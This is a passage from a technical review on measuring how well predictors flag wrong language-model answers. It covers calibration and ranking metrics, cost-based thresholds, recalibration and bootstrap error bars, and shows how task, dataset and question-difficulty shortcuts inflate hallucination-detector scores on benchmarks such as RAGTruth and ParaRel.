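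Log loss, which logistic regression minimises during fitting, punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the sum of squared differences and 4.6 to the sum for log loss. Raising the score to 0.9999 barely changes the first number but doubles the second. For all four measures except AUROC, lower is better:

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
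|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores above | 0.86 | 0.082 | 0.126 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 |

The second predictor gives every answer the same score, the base rate, which is the overall share of correct answers. It is perfectly calibrated and has the better ECE, but its scores do not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score and log loss account for this because they also measure how well a predictor separates answers that are likely to be correct from those that are not. When answers are grouped by score, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a group's score and its share of correct answers, a, plus the average of a(1 − a). For the first predictor, these two parts are 0.012 and 0.115, and better calibration can remove only the first.

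Raw confidence scores can also be less accurate as probabilities than a constant guess at the base rate. Ding treated the share of repeated answers that agreed as a probability and compared it with whether the majority answer was right. For gpt-4.1 on the GPQA science questions, the ECE was 0.41 and the Brier score was 0.42. Since 48% of its majority answers were right, a constant guess of 0.48 would have a Brier score of 0.25. The best of Ding's six GPQA conditions, gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, had a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.24 for a constant guess. In all six conditions, agreement ranked the answers better than chance but had a worse Brier score than a constant guess.

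Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration error for scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy. It tests whether answers with less uncertainty are more often right by comparing each answer's rank by uncertainty with its rank by expected correctness. An uninformative continuous score has a rank-calibration error of 0.5, however small its ECE. Huang and colleagues also prove that rank-calibration error and ECE can take any combination of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither can replace the other.

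An estimated ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Scores vary within a group, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and make the estimate too low. Very small groups can make it too high, since even a perfectly calibrated predictor will show an average gap of about 0.09 in a group of 20 answers that all score 0.5. A builder should report the number of groups and try both groups of equal width and groups with equal numbers of answers. In Ding's data, the two methods gave ECEs within 0.01 of each other.

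### Withholding answers

If an operator shows only the answers with the highest scores, coverage is the share shown, selective accuracy is the share of those that are correct, and risk is the share that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the operator withholds more answers. The same 1,000 answers give these points:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Correct answers shown | Selective accuracy | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
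|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 700 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 900 | 90% | 686 | 76% | 24% | 14 |
| 700 | 70% | 630 | 90% | 10% | 70 |
| 400 | 40% | 372 | 93% | 7% | 328 |

Dropping the 300 lowest-scored answers removes 230 wrong answers and 70 correct ones, which raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. Dropping the next 300 removes only 42 wrong answers, along with 258 correct ones.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It depends strongly on the target model's accuracy. Random scores have an AURC about equal to the model's error rate, and Huang and colleagues point out that any score will look good on such a measure if the model is very accurate. A report of AURC should therefore also give the values for random and perfect ordering.

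Comparisons can mislead when some answers have no confidence score. Ding tested several confidence signals for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions, and the model's stated confidence had the best AURC, 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement. But a program could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions, and Ding warns that these were a favourable subset. An operator would still have to handle the other 11, and one fair treatment is to rank them last.

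### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let c be the cost of showing a wrong answer and h the cost of withholding an answer, for example the price of having a person answer instead. Showing an answer that has probability p of being correct costs (1 − p)c on average. This is less than h when

p > 1 − h/c

If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a withheld one, the threshold is 0.8. If it costs eight times as much, the threshold is 0.875. With h = 1, the total costs for the 1,000 answers are:

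| Answers shown | Total cost, c = 5 | Total cost, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 900 | 1,170 | 1,812 |
| 700 | 650 | 860 |
| 400 | 740 | 824 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first case it is cheapest to show 700 answers, and in the second 400. The second case also shows what poor calibration costs. The 300 answers that score 0.90 pass the threshold of 0.875, but only 86% of them are right. An operator who applies the formula to the raw scores would show them and pay 860 instead of 824. (If withholding costs h only when the answer was correct, the threshold is c/(c + h) instead.)

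A builder can avoid relying on calibration by computing the total cost at every possible threshold on the validation data and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. The same method works for an accuracy target. Choosing the threshold on the test data would inflate the result, so the builder should fix it first and then report the coverage and accuracy it achieves on the test data. That accuracy may miss the target. With 200 answers shown and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about two percentage points in either direction, even if all the answers belong to different questions.

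### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability of being right. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression with the original score as its only feature. For a score p that is already a probability, a convenient form is

new p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where a stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability should never fall as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score and, wherever a lower-scoring group has a larger share of correct answers than the next group up, merges the two and gives them their common share. Labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Fitted to the four groups above, the two methods give:

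| Share correct | Original score | Logistic scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| ECE | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0 |

Logistic scaling, with a = 0.95 and b = −0.69, halves the error but cannot remove it because the true relation has a different shape. Isotonic regression matches the shares exactly, but only on the answers used to fit it. With little data, it also fits chance patterns, and a small group with no errors gets a probability of exactly 1, which makes log loss infinite if a new answer in that range is wrong. Logistic scaling is safer with a few hundred answers, and isotonic regression becomes a good option with a few thousand.

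Neither logistic scaling nor isotonic regression can repair a score that goes down where accuracy goes up. Logistic scaling with a positive slope a keeps the order of the answers, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest grouping answers by score and replacing each score with the share of correct answers in its group, without requiring that share to rise with the score. For semantic entropy with GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, this reduced the rank-calibration error from 0.059 to 0.026.

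Recalibration needs questions the predictor was not trained on. A random forest may give its training answers scores close to 0 or 1 that are nearly always right, because it has partly memorised their labels. Fitting a scaling curve to those answers would leave the scores almost unchanged, although new answers with a score of 0.99 might be right only 80% of the time. Other answers to the training questions have the same problem, since the forest may have memorised the questions. Setting questions aside leaves less data for training, but cross-validation avoids this loss. Each fold gets its scores from a predictor trained on the other folds, and the builder fits the curve to all those scores together. The builder does not use the test questions at any point in this process.

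### Comparing decisions with simpler rules

Better scores do not always lead to better decisions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five answers to one question, where one is correct and the other four are the same wrong answer. Scoring the correct answer 2 and each of the others 1 ranks them perfectly. But if the operator adds up the scores for each distinct answer and picks the largest total, the operator still picks the wrong answer, which totals 4 against 2 for the correct one.

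An operator should compare a routing rule with always using one model, as well as with random routing. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to a larger model when a smaller one gave inconsistent answers. Its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 0.36, compared with 0.34 for random routing. Always using gpt-4.1-mini, the middle of the three models, reached 0.40.

Zhou and colleagues had more success on mathematics and science questions with five open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. Their system used token probabilities early in a response to decide how many responses to draw, and those near the end to weight the votes. It reached an average accuracy of 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote among 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens. A majority vote among 32 responses, which is a fairer comparison, reached 78.27% with 12.5% as many tokens as the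 256-response vote. Most of the saving therefore came from drawing fewer responses, and the probabilities added about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for a modest increase in tokens.

### Error bars with repeated answers

All these scores come from a limited number of questions, so they need error bars. Ten answers to one question give less information than ten answers to ten different questions, because the answers to a hard question tend to all be wrong.

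For a simple average such as accuracy, the size of the effect follows from the variance of a sum. Let each of m questions have K answers, let σ² be the variance of one label, and let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same question. The sum of a question's K labels has K variance terms and K(K − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the question's average, and dividing by m gives that of the overall average:

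variance of accuracy = σ² / (mK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for mK independent answers. The factor in brackets is called the design effect.

In the running example, each answer is again independently right or wrong at its question's success rate of 0.9 or 0.1. The variance of a label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance of two answers to the same question is the variance of the success rates, 0.4² = 0.16, so their correlation is ρ = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. With ten answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76, and the 10,000 answers carry about as much information on accuracy as 10,000 / 6.76 ≈ 1,479 independent ones. The standard error is therefore 1.3 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 that 10,000 independent answers would give.

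Drawing more answers per question would hardly help. With 100 answers per question, the equivalent number of independent answers would rise only to 1,554, and it cannot exceed 1,000 / 0.64 ≈ 1,563. Spreading the original 10,000 answers over 2,000 questions, five for each, would raise it to 2,809.

The design effect assumes the same correlation in every group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that works directly from the data. It adds up the differences from the overall average within each group of related scores, squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores. On Anthropic models, the resulting standard error was 3.05 times as large as one that treats scores as independent for DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages.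 It was only 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test. The problem appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the running example, ignoring the repeated answers makes the standard error 62% too small.

### Resampling questions

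Miller's formula also works for the Brier score and log loss, which are averages over answers. AUROC compares pairs of answers, so a bootstrap is simpler. It imitates drawing new test sets by sampling from the existing one. To compare predictors A and B:

1. Score all the test answers with both predictors, and keep the scores fixed.
2. If there are m test questions, draw m of them at random with replacement, so that some occur twice or more and others not at all.
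3. Take all the answers to each drawn question, and repeat them if the question was drawn more than once.
4. Compute the AUROC of A and of B on this sample, and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 2,000 times.
6. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

If questions share passages or people, step 2 should draw whole groups. For within-question AUROC, Zhou and colleagues keep track of the original questions, so that two copies of a question in one sample do not count as different questions. The same steps give intervals for ECE, average precision or accuracy at a fixed threshold. This resampling is still needed after a question-level split. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains, for patients with several images each, that splitting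 the data by patient keeps the score from being biased, while resampling whole patients gives the right uncertainty around it.

Step 4 uses the same sample for both predictors because they tend to find the same questions hard. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the two have a correlation of 0.9 across samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.02² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.009

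Treating the predictors as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.028, so a difference of 0.03 would look like noise. That difference is more than three standard errors when the correlation between the predictors is taken into account. Overlap between two separate confidence intervals therefore does not show that the predictors are equally good.

A difference can also be clearly above zero but too small to matter. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a paired bootstrap over whole questions or prompts to measure what hidden states add to a predictor that already uses the text, token probabilities and repeated answers. The target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered cybersecurity questions. On an open-ended task, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029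 and 0.060, respectively. All four confidence intervals were above zero, but only the one for Llama on multiple-choice questions was entirely above 0.02, a margin that Li and colleagues had fixed in advance. On the open-ended task, the predictor was already close to the maximum AUROC without hidden states, so it had little room to improve.

### Seeds and questions

Many papers report an average over several random seeds with a standard deviation. If all the runs use the same test questions, this standard deviation leaves out the variation from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Both models give the same answers every time, so repeating the test shows no variation. But for a model that is right half the time, the number correct has a standard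 deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of 2 is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

Seeds can still matter a lot when the comparison is paired. Pairing cancels much of the noise from differences in question difficulty, and Wang found that randomness in the answers was then usually the larger source of noise. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

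For a reliability predictor, the seed affects how a random forest grows and how the data are split into folds. The bootstrap above keeps the fitted predictors fixed, so it does not measure this variation. A good compromise is to train both predictors with several seeds, compute the AUROC difference for each seed within every bootstrap sample, and average over the seeds before taking percentiles. Li and colleagues similarly averaged the difference over three repetitions of their cross-validation. The spread between seeds belongs in the report as a separate number, because an operator will deploy only one fitted predictor.

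### Correctness as a stand-in for uncertainty

Chen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to these measurements. Researchers can't observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so they test whether uncertainty scores predict correct answers. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it consistently, a score that accurately measures its low uncertainty will do badly on this test. Although one could blame the model rather than the score, Chen and colleagues argue that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever it shows about the model's beliefs.

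A reliability predictor mostly avoids this dispute because its stated target is correctness. A low score for a false answer is correct even if the target model repeats that answer every time and shows no uncertainty. Chen and colleagues explicitly exempt classifiers trained on correctness labels from their criticism and recommend moving towards them. Their objection to unreliable labels still applies. The main objection also applies if a researcher presents a high AUROC as a measurement of the target model's own uncertainty, because the predictor may have learned to detect errors that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect.

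## Scores earned by recognising the question or the task

A question-level split keeps the test questions out of the training data, but the training and test sets usually have the same topics, tasks and datasets. If the target model does better on some of these than on others, a predictor can learn which ones and use this to predict correctness on new questions. Such a pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts correctness in the test data but doesn't depend on the particular answer.

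Suppose a researcher pools two datasets of equal size, and the target model answers 80% of the first and 20% of the second correctly. A predictor recognises only which dataset a question comes from, and scores every answer 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. Draw one correct and one wrong answer:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | Credit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | Second dataset | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
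| Same dataset as the wrong answer | Either | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Second dataset | First dataset | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80, but within each dataset every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. Splitting the training and test data by question makes no difference, because the predictor can still recognise which dataset a new question comes from.

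For two datasets of equal size with accuracies a and b, where a is the higher, the same calculation gives

pooled AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / [2(a + b)(2 − a − b)]

A gap of ten percentage points in accuracy between the two datasets gives the predictor an AUROC of 0.55 when the accuracies are 55% and 45%, but 0.64 when they are 95% and 85%. A pooled AUROC also depends partly on how many questions the researcher took from each dataset. If 90% of the questions came from the first dataset in the original example, the same predictor would score 0.64 instead of 0.80.

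### Task types in RAGTruth

This has happened with RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark of answers that language models wrote from supplied material. The tasks were question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Human annotators marked the unsupported parts, and an answer counts as faulty if it has at least one. The labels therefore show whether the supplied material supports the answer, which is narrower than correctness.

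*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, then the leading detector on RAGTruth among those that use a model's internal activity. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the target model attends to the supplied text and how much its later processing steps change the hidden state. The paper compared it with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer as faulty and passes everything else. For answers from Llama-2 7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, against 0.733 and 0.746 for ReDeEP's two variants, but it correlated better with the labels (0.449, against 0.398 and 0.420).

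The rule scores so well because most of Llama-2 7B's faulty answers come from one task. The published figures imply that 123 of the 150 data-to-text test answers were faulty, compared with 52 of 150 in question answering and 51 of 150 in summarising. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 faulty answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 sound ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no score, these rates give 0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121) / 2 ≈ 0.71.

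Matching the rule's score does not prove that ReDeEP relies on the task type. Better evidence comes from testing the variant that measures individual tokens on one task at a time:

| Target model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarising | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

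For all three models, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. On Llama-2 7B's data-to-text answers, ReDeEP did worse than chance, so it tended to rate faulty answers as safer than sound ones.

ReDeEP would probably compare even worse with a task rule on Llama-3 8B's answers. Dubanowska and colleagues report that 88% of the model's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 22% of its summaries were faulty. If each task had the same number of answers, a rule that ranked answers only by task, in this order, would have an AUROC of about 0.80, above ReDeEP's 0.753.

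A classifier that reads hidden states can easily pick up the task. The data-to-text prompts contain data in JSON, a format full of brackets and quotation marks, and a logistic regression on Llama-2 7B's final hidden state recognised that task with an AUROC of 1.0. Logistic regressions trained to detect faulty answers scored 0.795 on the pooled data and between 0.638 and 0.690 on single tasks. They lost a good deal, then, but kept more than ReDeEP did. (These are results for the best layer, so they may be slightly too high.)

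Dubanowska and colleagues point out that RAGTruth itself is not the problem, since the paper that introduced it reports results for each task separately. They recommend testing every detector against simple rules based on known features of the dataset.

### Pooling answers from several models

The same happens when a test set mixes answers from several language models. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that reads the source text, the question and the finished answer. They tested it on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 450 from each of six models. Their best predictor averages the probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported phrases.

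| Predictor | All answers pooled | Average over the six models | Average over the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| Probe and phrase detector | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.901 |

Pooling the six models' answers raised the combined predictor's AUROC by 0.028. The share of faulty answers ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so anything in the text that reveals which model wrote an answer also helps predict errors. The six published error rates imply that a rule based only on which model wrote the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.72. The rise of 0.028 is small by comparison because the predictor already ranked answers well within each model, and a weaker predictor could gain more from pooling.

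This also applies to scores not trained on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues ran MiniCheck, a ready-made model for checking claims against a source, on the same answers. It scored 0.663 on the pooled data but only 0.490 to 0.605 on individual tasks. Answer length alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.664, but it was useful only in question answering (0.712) and close to chance in the other two tasks (0.515 and 0.482).

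Rathmayr and colleagues tested how much the probe's performance depended on answer length by sorting the answers into ten groups by length and comparing answers only within a group. The AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance. A builder can run the same test on any suspected shortcut recorded in the data, such as topic, source dataset or question type.

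### Question-only baselines

Comparing answers within groups works only for shortcuts that researchers have thought of. A question-only baseline, which learns to predict correctness from the question's text alone, can use any sign of difficulty in the wording, including patterns the researchers never noticed.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such baselines for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They turned each question into a list of numbers with SentenceBERT and trained a classifier on the lists. SentenceBERT has 22.7 million parameters, far too few to store most of the answers. The classifier's AUROC was still 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 subject areas, and between 0.667 and 0.701 on five other datasets. A probe on LLaMA's own hidden state, taken just before the model begins its answer,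 reached 0.888 on ParaRel. Given the baseline, that score is weaker evidence than it would seem alone that the hidden state encodes whether the model knows the answer.

Seo and colleagues describe several patterns that such a baseline can exploit:

- Subject area. On ParaRel, LLaMA's accuracy was close to 0 or 100% in many areas.
- Question type. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, LLaMA got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.
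- Incomplete answer keys. ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, the predictor learns to expect a "wrong" label for all of them.
- Questions that depend on the date, such as someone's current age, which language models often get wrong.

The third pattern is a labelling error rather than a sign of difficulty. It raises the scores of both the baseline and the hidden-state probe, and correcting the answer key would remove both gains.

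They then removed the patterns they could identify. For ParaRel, they trained on 15 subject areas and tested on the other 16. The baseline fell from 0.826 to 0.576 and the hidden-state probe from 0.888 to 0.703. With LLaMA-3-70B, the probe fell from 0.899 to 0.687, so a larger target model didn't help. Leaving out HotpotQA's comparison questions, which ask for yes or no or for one of two named options, lowered the probe there from 0.806 to 0.732 and the baseline to 0.554. (The paper gives two values for the baseline before this change, 0.701 and 0.684.)

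Some of the probe's drop in performance on ParaRel could have a cause other than the loss of a shortcut. Hidden states might represent missing knowledge about geography differently from missing knowledge about music. A classifier trained on one subject could then fail on the other, even though both signals are real.

A single confidence number did slightly better than the probe on the new subject areas. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token. This average scored 0.731 there, compared with the probe's 0.703, but only 0.692 on the original test. The researchers argue that one number can encode little about a question's subject. That is plausible, but the number can still reflect how hard the question is for any model.

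### Do the two contributions add up?

Seo and colleagues go further and try to measure self-awareness by subtraction. They assume that the AUROC of a hidden-state probe is roughly the sum of a question-side and a model-side part, so that

model-side part ≈ AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the question-only baseline

On ParaRel, the difference is 0.888 − 0.826 ≈ 0.06 for the original test and 0.703 − 0.576 ≈ 0.13 for the new subject areas. They conclude that the probe uses model-side information more when the shortcuts are gone.

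AUROC doesn't add up in this way, because it can't exceed 1 and each improvement is harder than the last. Suppose that the question-side and model-side signals are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for correct and wrong answers. If z(A) is the point below which a standard normal distribution has a share A of its area, the best combination of the two signals satisfies

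z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

A model-side signal with an AUROC of 0.70 on its own would then contribute very different amounts in the two tests:

| Question-side signal alone | Model-side signal alone | Both | Gain over the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.826 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 0.576 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The gain more than quadruples although the model-side signal is the same. Under the same assumptions, the actual ParaRel results imply that the model-side signal alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78 on the original test and 0.69 on the new subject areas. The signal would therefore be weaker on the new subject areas, even though the gain calculated by subtraction doubles. The assumptions are surely too simple, but these calculations show that the size of the gain can't be compared between datasets.

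A second problem is that the text encoder and the target model's hidden state may encode the same information. For example, questions about obscure people are hard, and both may encode that a name is unusual. Subtraction attributes all the shared information to the question, so it can make the model-side part too small. It can also make that part too large, because a small encoder will miss some clues in the wording that an 8-billion-parameter model detects, and those clues would then be counted as self-awareness.

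Seo and colleagues present their method as a special case of the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, the Shapley value of the model-side signal would be

½ × [AUROC of both − AUROC of question] + ½ × [AUROC of model − 0.5]

The subtraction uses only the first bracket. Nobody can compute the second directly, because a hidden state always mixes information about the question with information about the model.

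The difference is still worth reporting if it is read only as what the hidden state adds to one particular text classifier. A weak baseline exaggerates this difference, so the baseline should use the same training questions, labels and split as the predictor and get as much tuning. If the target model receives a passage with the question, the baseline should receive it too. A second, cruder baseline that uses only known groups, such as task and source dataset, is also useful because it shows when those groups explain most of a score. A paired bootstrap over questions can then test whether the predictor's lead is larger than chance would produce.

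### Comparing answers to the same question

A question-only baseline gives every answer to a question the same score. Comparing only answers to the same question therefore removes everything it could contribute. If question q has several answers with scores s, some correct and some wrong, then

within-question AUROC = (1/N) Σ_q Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 if sᵢ > sⱼ, ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ, 0 otherwise]

where i runs over the correct answers to q, j over the wrong ones, and N is the total number of such pairs. Topic, task and difficulty are the same on both sides of each comparison, so they can't affect the result.

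Taubenfeld and colleagues call a closely related measure within-question discrimination. It is the share of the same pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, so a tie counts as zero instead of half a point. The two measures are equal when there are no ties, but a predictor that gives all answers the same score gets 0 on this measure and 0.5 on the other.

They introduced it because the usual measures had failed to predict which confidence score would best help choose among answers. The first column of figures in this table shows how many fewer responses a vote weighted by each score needed, compared with a plain majority vote of the same accuracy. The figures are averages over nine models and four datasets, with ten responses in the weighted vote:

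| Confidence score | Responses saved | Within-question discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Self-rating, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Self-rating, yes or no | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

The yes-or-no rating was the best calibrated and the least useful. Within-question discrimination put all four scores in the right order, although four scores are not many to test it on. (A yes-or-no rating must produce many ties, so 52.2% seems too high for a measure that gives them no credit. The calculation may have counted them as half.)

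Sharma and colleagues computed the within-question AUROC for the three hidden-state predictors from the splitting comparison. With a question-level split, HARP scored 0.775 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B when all answers were pooled, but only 0.678 within questions. Each cell below gives the pooled and then the within-question value:

| Target model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
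| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 → 0.678 | 0.854 → 0.785 | 0.878 → 0.821 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.796 → 0.678 | 0.891 → 0.835 | 0.892 → 0.827 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA | 0.799 → 0.827 | 0.828 → 0.819 | 0.879 → 0.881 |
| Llama, TyDiQA | 0.750 → 0.759 | 0.794 → 0.805 | 0.825 → 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, all three predictors have lower within-question scores than pooled scores, and HARP's drops most. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that more of HARP's pooled score comes from differences between questions. On TyDiQA, the two scores are nearly equal. One possible reason is that TyDiQA supplies a passage containing the answer, so its questions may differ less in how much the model needs to know. The within-question scores are less certain because each rests on only about 900 to 2,100 pairs. For HARP on TruthfulQA with Llama, the standard deviation over five splits was 0.08.

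### Same-question and different-question pairs

The largest comparison of this kind uses token probabilities rather than a trained predictor. Zhou and colleagues drew 512 responses from each of five reasoning models to 258 mathematics and science questions, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Their main score is the difference in log-probability between the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token, averaged over the whole response. They then took pairs of one correct and one wrong response and counted how often the correct one scored higher:

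| Target model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was close to the different-question AUROC in the second column. For Gemma 4 26B, the pooled AUROC was 0.763, but the AUROC among responses to the same question was at chance level. The different-question AUROC was higher than the same-question AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and token-probability score, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 47 of them.

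The result is less clear when both measures use the same questions. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds to the second column but not to the first. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on only the 865 of 1,290 model-question combinations that had both correct and wrong responses. To measure differences between questions, they checked how often, in a pair of questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also had the higher average score. This measure fell from 0.740 on all questions to 0.666 on the restricted set. The within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the confidence interval for the gap between 0.666 and 0.615 included zero.

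For Gemma 4 26B the order reversed, with 0.498 between questions and 0.568 within them. The interval for that difference was wide (−0.28 to 0.17), so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, part of the advantage in recognising hard questions comes from the extreme cases.

The within-question value also depends on the weighting. For Gemma 4 26B, it is 0.498 if every pair counts equally and 0.568 if every question does. When pairs count equally, a question with five correct and five wrong answers contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine correct and one wrong contributes 9, so questions near 50% accuracy have the most influence. Sharma and colleagues and Taubenfeld and colleagues both weight pairs equally. A report should state which weighting it uses.

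### Questions that drop out

A question contributes to the within-question AUROC only if the target model gave at least one correct and one wrong answer to it. This requirement removed a third of the combinations in the study by Zhou and colleagues. In the NQ-Open data of Sharma and colleagues, Qwen answered 360 questions correctly at least once, so at most those 360 could count.

The number of questions that remain also depends on how many answers are sampled for each. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both right and wrong answers is 18% with two samples, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. Studies that draw different numbers of samples therefore use different sets of questions, even when they start from the same dataset.

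This measure leaves out some of the most important questions. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it in all ten answers, there is no correct answer to compare them with, so the measure does not penalise a predictor that confidently rates all ten as correct. A pooled AUROC does count such errors, which is one reason to report both.

### When recognising difficulty is legitimate

The easy-or-hard predictor in the running example improved accuracy by recognising difficulty alone, so an operator who only wants to withhold doubtful answers can reasonably disagree with Seo and colleagues, who call the use of question-side patterns "benchmark hacking". Recognising difficulty also helps in deciding how much computation to use. Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens of a response contained most of the information about the question's difficulty but almost none about whether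 that particular response was correct.

The operator has to measure the predictor again if the groups' error rates or shares of the traffic change. The trained predictor should also beat a rule that needs no training. If the operator already knows that a request is data-to-text, a table of error rates by task can replace a classifier that infers the task from hidden states.

A predictor that relies on groups can also misjudge individual answers. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak in history but usually right about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that has learned only the subject area would withhold the model's correct answers about Lincoln along with its wrong answers about everyone else. Predicted probabilities can also be less well calibrated within a group than overall. The calibration error of Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe was 0.073 on the pooled answers but reached 0.121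 on single tasks. An operator who shows only answers above a fixed probability should check the calibration in each large group.

Recognising a question's difficulty doesn't help choose among several answers to it. Claims about self-knowledge need different evidence depending on what the model is said to know. If the claim is that it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, its within-question AUROC must be above 0.5. That isn't required if the claim is that it can tell which questions it is able to answer, because a model that did this perfectly might give the same score to all ten answers to a question, and its within-question AUROC would then be 0.5. A clear lead over a strong question-only baseline would support this second claim, as would a test like Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, in which a question's general difficulty is the same for both.

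## Testing on new topics, tasks and models

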